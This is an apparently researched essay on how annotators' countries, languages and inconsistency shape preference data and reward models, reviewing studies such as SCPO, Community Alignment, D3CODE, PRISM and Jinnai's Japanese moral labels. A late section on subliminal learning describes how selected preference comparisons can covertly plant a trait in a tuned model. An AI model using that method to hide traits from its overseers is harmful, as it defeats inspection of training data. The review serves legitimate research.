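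A poll that Chua and colleagues cite is better evidence of division between groups. In 2024 the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian pollster, asked young people about special privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples). Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among young Malays, 73% supported them, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would give the two positions about the same score.

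### Training for separate communities

If a dataset records where annotators live, a developer can train a reward model for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using comparisons from PRISM. Its method, SCPO, starts from a general reward model and drops the comparisons where that model already ranks the answers as the country's annotators did. It then gives each remaining comparison less weight the more confidently the general model ranks the annotators' rejected answer higher.

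In the job example, the general model scores A 0.80 higher than B. If an annotator from the second group picks B, the default settings give that choice a weight of e^(−0.80) = 0.45. If the model scored A 3 points higher, the weight would be 0.05. Oh and colleagues want to keep subtle cultural differences while limiting the effect of errors and harmful preferences. They treat a large disagreement as more likely to be an error or a harmful preference, although a deeply held moral difference would look the same.

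SCPO helped most in Mexico, where the reward model correctly predicted 67.7% of annotators' choices, up from 60.9% with ordinary training on the country's data. Averaged over the seven countries, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.7%, or to 63.4% after tuning. With default settings, SCPO beat ordinary training in only three of the countries. When training started from Tülu 3, a larger reward model, the full method did worse than ordinary training (61.4% against 62.9%), and weighting comparisons without dropping any did about as well as ordinary training (63.0%).

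Oh and colleagues also tested the models on only the comparisons where a country's annotators disagreed with the general model. The tuned version of SCPO matched the annotators' preferences 28.7% of the time, barely more than ordinary training at 27.4%. Dropping the comparisons where the two agreed, without reweighting the rest, raised this to 63.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 46.9%. Oh and colleagues regard a very high score on this test as a sign of bias, so the low figure is partly intended, but it means that SCPO mostly keeps the general model's preference where a country's annotators reject it.

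The data was also entirely in English, so the Mexican and Chilean models learned from people writing to chatbots in English. Oh and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to preferences expressed in Spanish or Hebrew, and that treating a country as one community can hide minorities within it. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) proposes going further by adapting models to individual users within shared safety limits, but acknowledges that this could trap people in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate.

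Knowing which group each annotator belongs to doesn't settle what a single shared model should do. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each group and averaging the scores. For the job question, that would raise the gap in A's favour from 0.80 to 1.12, so the shared model would steer the second group's users towards the job even more strongly. Knowing the groups would help those users only if the model could respond to them differently.

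### Whether a choice expresses a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotators always have a preference to record, so they looked for people who had judged the same thing more than once. One PRISM annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person scored two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

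When the same annotator rated near-identical material in PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. For similar prompts in PluriHarms, the figure was 36%, although some of those prompts differed in how harmful they were. The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which identical material received scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% to people having no real preference and 32% to people forming one on the spot. For example, one annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

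Those percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, and the researchers assigned the causes by looking at the content. The evidence also comes from scores out of 100, which people may use differently from day to day even if they would reliably pick the same answer from a pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier, and that an annotator who picks A 75% of the time may have a weak preference worth learning from. Their results are a good reason to test for missing preferences, but they don't show how often preferences are missing when people compare two answers.

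Choices made by annotators who have no preference can look like a cultural divide. The table shows three populations that all choose A 69% of the time. In the third, which the model of Saravanan and colleagues allows, people with no preference flip a fair coin.

| Population | Picks A | Same annotator favours A twice | Has no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% pick A with probability 0.9, 30% with probability 0.2 | 69% | 57.9% | 0% |
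| Everyone picks A with probability 0.69 | 69% | 47.6% | 0% |
| 46.8% always pick A, 8.8% always pick B, 44.4% flip a coin | 69% | 57.9% | 44.4% |

Asking each annotator the same question twice distinguishes the second population from the other two, but a "no preference" option is needed to distinguish the first from the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeated questions and such an option to measure the average preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of people without a preference. Their proof assumes that an annotator's two answers are related only through the annotator's stable views. Annotators who remember and repeat their first answer would make the disagreement look more lasting than it is.

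Lasting disagreement isn't necessarily moral disagreement either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect people who interpret the criterion differently but apply their interpretation reliably. If annotators in Beijing understand *bu daode* as "uncivilised" and American annotators understand "immoral" as "seriously wrong", each group could answer consistently while judging different things.

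## Preferences in five countries: whether the answers on offer let people express them

Annotators can choose only among the answers they see. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that draws comfort from their faith, and others would rather read that healing takes time. If the developer's model writes four secular answers, a religious annotator picks the kindest or clearest of them, and the religious preference is missing from the data. Recruiting more religious annotators or training a separate reward model for them wouldn't help.

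*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is the study behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset. The researchers surveyed people in five countries about which answers they prefer, then checked how often language models produce such answers.

### The survey

The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four answers to each. Three of the answers differed in the values they expressed, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. Llama also wrote the other three, which the researchers selected and labelled. Professional translators put the English prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and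 Hindi, but half the Indian participants chose to read the English versions.

For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. That survey includes questions about how important God is in people's lives, whether abortion is justifiable and how proud they are of their country. Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scales that explain why certain answers tend to go together.

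One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while those at the other end give these less weight and are more open to social change. The second scale runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first and tend to have low trust and tolerance. Those at the self-expression end emphasise personal autonomy, equality, the environment and having a say in decisions.

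One prompt asked how to create a budget. The survival answer put rent and food first and recommended an emergency fund. The self-expression answer asked what brings the user joy and suggested moving money towards creative pursuits. The balanced answer combined the two, and Llama's default answer explained how to split income between needs, wants and savings.

Zhang and colleagues scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice as 0. They averaged each person's scores on each scale. In all five countries the averages clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

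The five countries' distributions looked much alike, and the two scales did not explain differences between countries on these prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were about everyday, non-political matters. Translation may also have contributed, since people in Brazil and Italy chose among answers that an American company's model had first written in English. Either way, the survey is evidence that preferences vary within countries, but it doesn't show a moral divide between them.

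Some of the variation within countries is probably noise. On average, 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, and the main analysis excluded every choice of Llama's default answer. Americans chose the default 61% of the time. If it was equally popular on all prompts, a typical American contributed five or six choices to the analysis, or about three per scale. If someone made three choices at random among the other three answers, there would still be a 74% chance that their average differed from 0.5.

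A pilot study makes it unlikely that the variation is all noise. About 200 people in each country wrote the replies they would have liked to receive. When the researchers sorted these replies by the values they expressed, the same two scales stood out. One could estimate how much of the variation in the main survey is stable by checking whether people who chose traditional answers to half of the prompts also chose them for the other half.

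The researchers left out the default answer because it usually fell at the secular-rational or self-expression end, which gave that end two answers and the other end one. But the default was the most popular choice in some countries by a wide margin. Italians picked it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

The default answer was often the most useful one. For a question about changing a flat tyre, the self-expression answer described the job as potentially meditative, and the survival answer offered a step-by-step guide but didn't include one. The default gave instructions for loosening the lug nuts and jacking up the car. People may have chosen it for reasons that have little to do with their values. Its lower share in India could reflect different tastes, awkward translations or less careful answering.

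### What 21 models wrote

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models and let them answer freely. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced one from the survey and label which was more secular-rational, or which leaned more toward self-expression values. On the survey answers, GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' 80–84% of the time for the first scale and 88–91% for the second.

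In English, nearly all the models scored towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers report that the models' scores matched only 41% of human preference scores, counting a person as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two scales. If the lowest model scores were 0.6 and 0.7, for instance, someone who scored 0.5 and 0.9 would not count as matched.

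The 41% therefore measures how much the two sets of scores overlap, not the share of people who would be satisfied with a model's answer. That share could be much higher, given how often participants chose Llama's default. The tested models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind those of late 2026.

Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B was asked for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, it wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in its English answer. In Hindi, it stressed that Wikipedia is free, neutral and saves time.

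The Indian participants' scores were much like everyone else's, so we can't conclude that the models had adapted to Indian users. Another reason for caution is that *Multilingual != Multicultural*, which compared models' answers with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, found no consistent relationship between how well a model handles a language and how well it matches the values of the people who speak it.

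The lean in English also appears in a different kind of test. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asked models ten survey questions in English and used their answers to place them on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Every model that gave usable answers fell in the self-expression half, including Qwen2.5 models developed in China. The researchers attribute this less to training data than to the short English questionnaire, and leave open whether the result holds for other languages and questions.

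Zhang and colleagues' results partly answer that question, because their models wrote ordinary replies in five languages. But their scores depend on a different instrument. If a "balanced" answer was slightly traditional, a neutral reply would look secular by comparison.

### Four answers that are nearly the same

Developers usually collect candidate answers by running the same prompt several times. The model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Zhang and colleagues drew four answers per prompt at a temperature of 1 and checked whether at least one expressed a given value. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets of four contained an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values.

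Changing the temperature did not reliably increase the range of values expressed in the responses. A higher temperature makes unusual words more likely, but a model can still produce four condolences that are worded differently and are all secular.

The narrowing may start before developers collect any preference comparisons. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked models 1,320 questions, such as which values shape family life, and told them to choose the place themselves. Across 24 languages, eight post-trained models (those already trained to follow instructions) mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official. Otherwise, they most often chose Japan and the United States.

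The researchers then compared eight base models, which have learned only to predict text, with their post-trained versions. This test was in English only. After post-training, the average number of answers mentioning Japan rose from 148 to 341, and the average for the United States rose from 299 to 343. The average fell from 146 to 92 for India and from 34 to 14 for Mexico. The post-trained models named more countries in total but mentioned most of them only rarely.

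The researchers could also test versions of OLMo, an open family of models, from the middle of post-training. Olmo 3 7B mentioned Japan 35 times as a base model, 395 times after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 478 times after the rest of its training. In OLMo 2 7B, mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 and then to 566. Most of the increase therefore came during supervised fine-tuning, which usually precedes training on preferences. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data is the main source of the bias.

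The comparison between base and post-trained models is imperfect. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them worked examples that named two countries, and discarded answers that merely repeated those countries. The base models also left 243 questions unanswered on average, compared with 13 for the post-trained models. But when the researchers gave three post-trained OLMo models the same worked examples, the preference for Japan and the United States largely remained.

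Choosing Japan as an example is also different from expressing Japanese values. Still, if fine-tuning narrows the values in a model's answers the way it narrows the choice of countries, annotators choose from a limited selection and can reinforce only the values still in it.

### Asking for different answers

When a model writes four answers separately, none of them affects the others. If each has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four has a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of containing at least one traditional answer, the same as the average that Zhang and colleagues measured. To raise that chance to 60%, a developer would need 23 answers per prompt, far more than an annotator could sensibly compare.

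Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Their version is simple:

1. The developer gives the model the user's prompt once, with an instruction to write four responses that "represent diverse values".
2. The model writes the first response, which is often close to its usual answer.
3. It writes each later response with the earlier ones in view, so it tends to move away from what it has already written.
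4. The developer splits the text into four candidate answers and shows them to the annotator.

The instruction doesn't mention religion, security or either scale. When GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four separate times, every answer began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one said procrastination might be a sign that the user needed a break, and another suggested spending just five minutes on the task.

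With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. An annotator looking for a traditional answer would still find none in 40% of the sets.

### Tuning experiments on PRISM

Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset designed to capture disagreement, to test whether the choice of candidate answers affects training. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. The researchers invited them to discuss their values, topics that people in their community disagree about, and anything else they liked.

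Up to four different models answered a participant's first message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every rating is linked to a profile of the participant, which has let other researchers tune models on PRISM by country. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still skews white, Western and educated.

Zhang and colleagues kept the opening prompts and built three sets of candidate answers. The first contained separately written answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the second the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and the third negatively correlated answers from Llama. They replaced the participants' ratings with choices by the GPT-4o judge, which picked the winner in each set according to a single value, for example by always choosing the most traditional answer.

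They then tuned two Llama models on the results, using four methods, and the same judge compared the tuned model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that tuning made no difference on the chosen value. These are the win rates for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

| Value the judge rewarded | Separate answers, one model | Original PRISM answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
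|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Adding a traditional answer can help the model learn even in the secular-rational row, where models already lean that way. If all four candidates are about equally secular, the winner hardly differs from the losers, and the model has little to learn. A traditional answer provides a clear contrast, whichever side the judge prefers.

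Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe training on the standard candidates as a failure. Reinforcement learning with the original PRISM answers raised the smaller model's win rate for survival values to 65%. Negatively correlated answers also didn't always do better. When the researchers showed the smaller model ten examples of preferred answers instead of training it, the win rate for survival values was 43% with negatively correlated examples and 49% with examples from PRISM. Negatively correlated answers did better in the other comparisons, usually by a wide margin when the researchers trained the model.

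Because GPT-4o both labels the training data and judges the results, the experiment tests whether a model can learn what the judge rewards, even if GPT-4o's standard for "traditional" is slightly off. But a judge that applies one value to every prompt is much easier to learn from than thousands of people who also care about length, clarity and practical usefulness. The experiment is good evidence that a narrow range of candidate answers limits what training can achieve, but it doesn't show how well a model would learn from real annotators if the candidates were more varied.

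### The released comparisons

The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About 66% are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM, and annotators explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. In the first turn of a conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and Llama's default answer. In later turns, all four answers were negatively correlated.

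The dataset also shows which choices came from the same annotator. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore use one person's repeated choices, and choices among more than two answers, to study disagreement that pooling the choices would hide.

The dataset is less well suited to sensitive moral questions. Llama generated the ready-made prompts and was told to avoid topics such as mental and emotional health, politics and human rights, so they probably don't include a message from a grieving user. The instructions encouraged annotators to raise religion, family or politics in their own prompts, but a prompt invented by one annotator doesn't show how people elsewhere would have judged the same answers.

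Every annotator also needed some English, because the task instructions were in English and annotators had to write their reasons in English, even when they compared answers in Hindi. People who speak only Hindi therefore couldn't take part. Of the Indian annotators, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. Zhang and colleagues provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education.

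Finally, the candidate answers reflect Llama's version of diverse values. A Hindu son who has lost his father might now see and choose an answer that mentions faith. If none of the four answers mentions the funeral rites he feels he owes his father, the dataset will record that he prefers a religious answer to a secular one, but not that he feels it would be wrong to leave the rites undone. The two Inglehart-Welzel scales can't detect this omission because they measure broad priorities, not judgments about particular acts.

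## Traces of the annotator's country in offensiveness ratings and neutral conversations

Ratings of offensive comments are closer to judgments about particular acts than the choices in Zhang and colleagues' survey are, because each rating concerns one remark that somebody actually posted. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected such ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries for *D3CODE*. Many of the comments were about religion, gender or sexuality, where one would expect countries to differ. Researchers at Stanford later studied everyday conversations with no moral or political topic, where such differences seem much less likely. They tested whether a model tuned on one country's choices in these conversations would pick up that country's opinions on other matters.

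### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Davani and colleagues took 4,554 English comments from public datasets on toxic language. Half were comments that earlier annotators had tended to disagree about, 40% mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, and the rest used moral language. Each participant rated 40 items on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" (0) to "extremely offensive" (4), then filled in a questionnaire about moral values.

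*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a separate analysis of the same ratings, compared eight regions. Participants in Arab countries gave the highest average rating (1.19), followed by Latin Americans (1.13). Participants in Oceania and in a group of East Asian countries that included China gave the lowest (0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status. Half of the participants had read a definition of "extremely offensive". The regional differences were smaller in that half but remained, so different interpretations of the word explain only part of them.

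Country accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in ratings and region for another 0.7%, compared with 39.5% for individual annotators. Chinese participants gave unusually low ratings, and more than two-thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, a larger share than in any other country. The regional differences remained when the Chinese participants were excluded.

A small average difference can still change the label on a particular comment. One comment asked whether growing American support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. A majority of raters called it offensive in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups, but not in Oceania, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa or Western Europe. This is not a simple split between religious and secular places. It may also be unstable, because each region supplied only about four ratings per comment, and two or three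 people could decide its majority.

Annotators disagreed most about comments that mentioned a social group and least about comments chosen for their moral language, so moral language alone doesn't make a comment divisive.

All participants read the same comments in English, so translation can't explain the regional differences. But the study admitted only people who reported reading and writing English well, and for many of them English was a foreign language. Oddly, participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe were the most likely to say they didn't understand a comment (6% of the time, compared with 2% in East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa). Perhaps participants elsewhere were more inclined to guess, which would explain some of the regional difference.

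### How the ratings relate to moral values

The questionnaire measured six values from moral foundations theory, with fairness split into equality and proportionality (rewards that match contributions). Davani and colleagues found that differences in two of these values, care and purity, statistically accounted for part of the regional difference in ratings. Annotators who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity.

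They conclude that an individual's values matter more than the country's average. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The estimated effect of a country's average care score (0.27) was larger than the individual effect, but with only 21 countries it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The link between values and ratings may also partly reflect how people use rating scales. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will agree strongly with statements about care and also rate comments as very offensive. But if this habit fully explained the link, the other four values should have shown the same pattern, and they didn't.

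When Davani and colleagues sorted participants into six groups with similar moral values, none of the groups matched a region. The group with little concern for purity had the highest ratio of internal to external agreement among the moral groups, at 1.46. The highest ratio for any region was 1.36, for sub-Saharan Africa. But another moral group had a ratio of only 0.75, meaning its members agreed with outsiders more than with each other. A developer who recorded only country or only moral values would miss some of the differences associated with the other.

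### What later work has added

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety datasets, including D3CODE and PRISM, that record both annotators' demographics and where they come from. They assigned annotators to cultural zones on the Inglehart-Welzel map and tested whether the zone improved predictions that already used demographics such as age and gender. It did in six of the eight. Adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between annotators by 4.8% in D3CODE but by only 1.1% in PRISM. Even the PRISM figure may overstate the effect of culture on judgment, because participants rated their own conversations and may have asked about different things.

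Saakyan and colleagues also looked for comments that only annotators from one quadrant of the map would consider unsafe. In D3CODE they found 485 out of 4,453, or 10.9%. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five annotators from traditional, self-expression countries objected to it, and none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. A team that recruited only the second group would have labelled it safe. With so few annotators per comment, some of the 485 probably arose by chance, and under a stricter threshold the share across the datasets fell to about 3%.

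Saakyan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the ratings and prompted two others, but none of the four reliably predicted the verdicts from all four quadrants in D3CODE. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) used D3CODE to study whose judgments models resemble. Model profiles built from other datasets were consistently furthest from young men in sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. With profiles built from D3CODE itself, the closest groups varied by model.

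None of this tests whether differences between annotators change a model trained on their ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) tested this for gender, politics and ethnicity, but not for country. Models tuned on women's toxicity ratings wrote slightly less toxic text than models tuned on men's. But the effect was limited to the quality that people had rated, and tuning on women's toxicity ratings made no measurable difference to how emotionally aware the answers were. The Stanford researchers, by contrast, were looking for a change in opinions that the training data never mentioned.

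### Neutral conversations from four countries

Their data came from PRISM. They left out the conversations in which participants had been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects, and kept those in which participants could choose the topic. The remaining conversations are only roughly neutral, because participants could still bring up politics.

For each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), the researchers made about 600 comparisons by pairing a participant's highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one, provided the two were at least two points apart on a 100-point scale. That is a small gap, given that Ghafouri and colleagues found PRISM annotators often rated near-identical material 15 or more points apart. The researchers then used DPO to tune a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on each country's comparisons.

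To see whether the models had picked up national opinions, they used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 survey questions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compiled it from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. It gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. The test works in three steps:

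1. The model reads a question and assigns a probability to each option.
2. A formula compares those probabilities with the shares of a country's respondents. The result is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap at all.
3. The researchers average the results over all the questions that people in that country answered.

Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Overall, the model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring its answers closer to Russian opinion.

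*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes GlobalOpinionQA as the standard resource for opinion by country. It also points out that only data on individual respondents can show whether a model that matches a national average also matches the groups within that country.

The Stanford researchers calculated each model's "own-country advantage", which is its similarity to its own country minus its average similarity to the other three. They found no reliable advantage, since every 95% interval included zero. The plus and minus signs are also less informative than they seem, because all four models were closer to American and British opinion (about 0.74) than to Chilean and Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). The last column of the table shows the scores if the same model were used for all four countries, with similarities of 0.74 for the United States and the United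 Kingdom, 0.70 for Chile and 0.71 for Mexico.

| Country | Reported own-country advantage | Advantage if all four models were identical |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 | +0.023 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 | +0.023 |
| Chile | −0.033 | −0.030 |
| Mexico | −0.016 | −0.017 |

The two columns are nearly the same, so these scores mostly reflect how close Qwen already was to each country's opinions. Comparing different models on the same country's opinions is more informative. On Chilean opinion, the model tuned on British choices did better than the one tuned on Chilean choices by 0.0024, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from what the researchers were looking for.

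### Colons, question marks and a coin toss

The researchers also checked whether the American and British models wrote differently. They measured 22 features of style in 290 answers to 30 neutral prompts and found reliable differences in three. The American model used more colons and slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. All three differences were below 0.3 standard deviations.

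Even this may be too generous, because if you test 22 features at the usual 95% level, about one will look reliable by luck. With 290 answers, the standard formula also gives a margin of error of about 0.23 standard deviations. The difference in colons (0.27) exceeds that margin, but the differences in question marks (0.21) and vocabulary (0.17) do not.

Tuning two models on random halves of the American data would be a useful check. If they differed as much as the American and British models did, that gap between the American and British models could not be attributed to country.

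Finally, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess from the 22 features which of the two models had written an answer. It was right 52.67% of the time, ± 9.57 points. This isn't good evidence that the classifier beats chance, though the researchers say it does, because its lead over the 50% expected from pure guessing is much smaller than the spread.

The spread comes from dividing the answers into five parts and testing the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Its accuracy ranged from 45.83% to 60.83%. With results this scattered, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 59%, so a classifier that had learned nothing could easily have scored 52.67%.

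### Why the null result is weak evidence

The Stanford experiment could have missed a real effect for several reasons. The model had only half a billion parameters and had already absorbed opinions from a vast amount of text, and about 600 comparisons may not be enough to shift those opinions. More recent datasets are far larger. *PLURAL* (2026), for example, has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. The Chilean and Mexican results rested on roughly 200 to 500 survey questions, compared with about 1,000 for the other two countries. American and British opinions are also close enough on many questions that even a successful transfer would be hard to see.

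The experiment also lacked a positive control, a test expected to show an effect. The researchers could have tuned the same model on the PRISM conversations they left out. If that had changed its survey answers, the null result for neutral conversations would be more informative. If it hadn't, the likely cause would be the small model or the small dataset.

Some other evidence suggests such effects are hard to produce. Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions their model matched, although most of the model's human feedback came from North Americans. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), fine-tuning models for German culture improved their match with German survey answers in 18 of 48 comparisons, or 37.5%. For other countries, the figure was 38.0%.

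### When a model generates the data

The word "subliminal" comes from Cloud and colleagues (2025), who showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. In their best-known example, retold in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026), they told a model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on the numbers, then named the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows the same procedure with 10,000 samples, after filtering out any that refer to the trait.

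That set-up is much more favourable to transfer than the Stanford one. A single model with one strong preference produced all of the data, and the model trained on it started out identical to the first. In PRISM, hundreds of people with mixed opinions, none of whom resembles Qwen internally, chose between answers that various language models had written.

Aden-Ali and colleagues come closer to the Stanford question because they worked with ordinary preference comparisons. They gave a model an instruction, such as to reply in Spanish, and measured how much it raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one in each comparison. They then kept the comparisons with the largest increases. A model tuned on these comparisons replied in Spanish, even though none of the data was in Spanish. This also worked when the tuned model came from a different family than the first. Each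 comparison favours the trait only slightly, but the effect adds up over thousands of comparisons.

So preference data can carry a hidden trait, at least when someone selects it for that purpose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the method to pick 25,000 comparisons out of 740,000. There were only about 600 Chilean comparisons, and nobody selected them for how well they predicted Chilean opinion. If each comparison had the same faint leaning plus random noise, the leaning would be about six times easier to detect in 25,000 comparisons than in 600, because the noise grows only with the square root of the number of comparisons.

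Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, likewise found that more data strengthens such effects. They also found that subliminal learning is usually absent when training adjusts all of a model's weights, but can be strong with low-rank tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. The Stanford researchers used low-rank tuning, so their method could have transferred hidden traits, though they may have used too little data.

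### Charged and neutral material

Annotators' countries leave a small but repeatable trace in ratings of charged comments. There is no good evidence yet that their countries affect a model's opinions through ratings of neutral conversations. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the kind of material explains the different results. Davani and colleagues compared people's ratings of the same comments, about 150,000 ratings in all, while the Stanford researchers compared the survey answers of models tuned on about 2,400 choices between answers to different prompts. A fair test would have the same annotators judge both kinds of material and tune the same model on each.

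Neither study can show what happens across languages, because the annotators in both worked in English.

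## Japanese and English moral labels: separating language from annotators' country

To separate the effect of language from that of the annotators' country, Jinnai (2024), in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, trained models on Japanese and Western moral judgments, each in both Japanese and English. This took four training sets:

| Annotators' country | Text in Japanese | Text in English |
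|---|---|---|
| Japan | JCM (original) | JCM-EN (machine translation) |
| United States, Canada and Britain | ETHICS-JA (machine translation) | ETHICS (original) |

Jinnai then tested the models on Japanese moral questions. Training on ETHICS-JA should help more than training on JCM-EN if the language of the training text matters most, and less if the annotators' culture matters most.

### Where the judgments came from

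In *JCommonsenseMorality*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) built the JCM dataset by asking 50 Japanese crowdworkers to write 200 pairs of short sentences each. In each pair, one sentence describes something clearly wrong, such as throwing a stone into an offering box, and the other describes something similar but acceptable, such as throwing in an offering. Three other people then judged each sentence on its own, and the majority decided its label. The test set contains only sentences on which all three agreed.

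They largely followed the method used for the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote its short examples, and Hendrycks's team kept those on which at least four out of five other workers agreed. The team also added longer stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, keeping only those on which at least 95% of the votes agreed.

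Both teams avoided divisive subjects such as euthanasia and the death penalty, so the datasets record what each group finds obvious and leave out most disagreement within a country. An act that nearly all Japanese people condemn and nearly all Americans accept could still appear in the data, because each team checked for agreement only among its own annotators.

### How Jinnai trained the models

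Jinnai used three Japanese models that already followed instructions. CALM2 (7 billion parameters) and llm-jp (13 billion) were trained on Japanese and English text from the start. Swallow (7 billion) began as Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, and was then trained further on Japanese text.

The prompt asked in Japanese whether a sentence contained a moral or ethical error, and the model had to reply with a single Japanese character meaning "wrong" or "right". Jinnai tuned each model with DPO on about 14,000 items from each dataset, using the answer that matched the annotators' label as the chosen answer and the opposite one as the rejected answer.

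This task is much simpler than comparing two chatbot replies, which may both be defensible. In Jinnai's data, one answer is correct by definition, and nobody compared the two answers. The experiment can show whether moral labels transfer between languages, but not whether a model learns from training the intuitions behind an open-ended choice.

### Results on the Japanese test

The table shows how often each model's answer matched the label on JCM's test sentences:

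| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the prompt) | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| JCM: Japanese judgments in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| JCM-EN: Japanese judgments in English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
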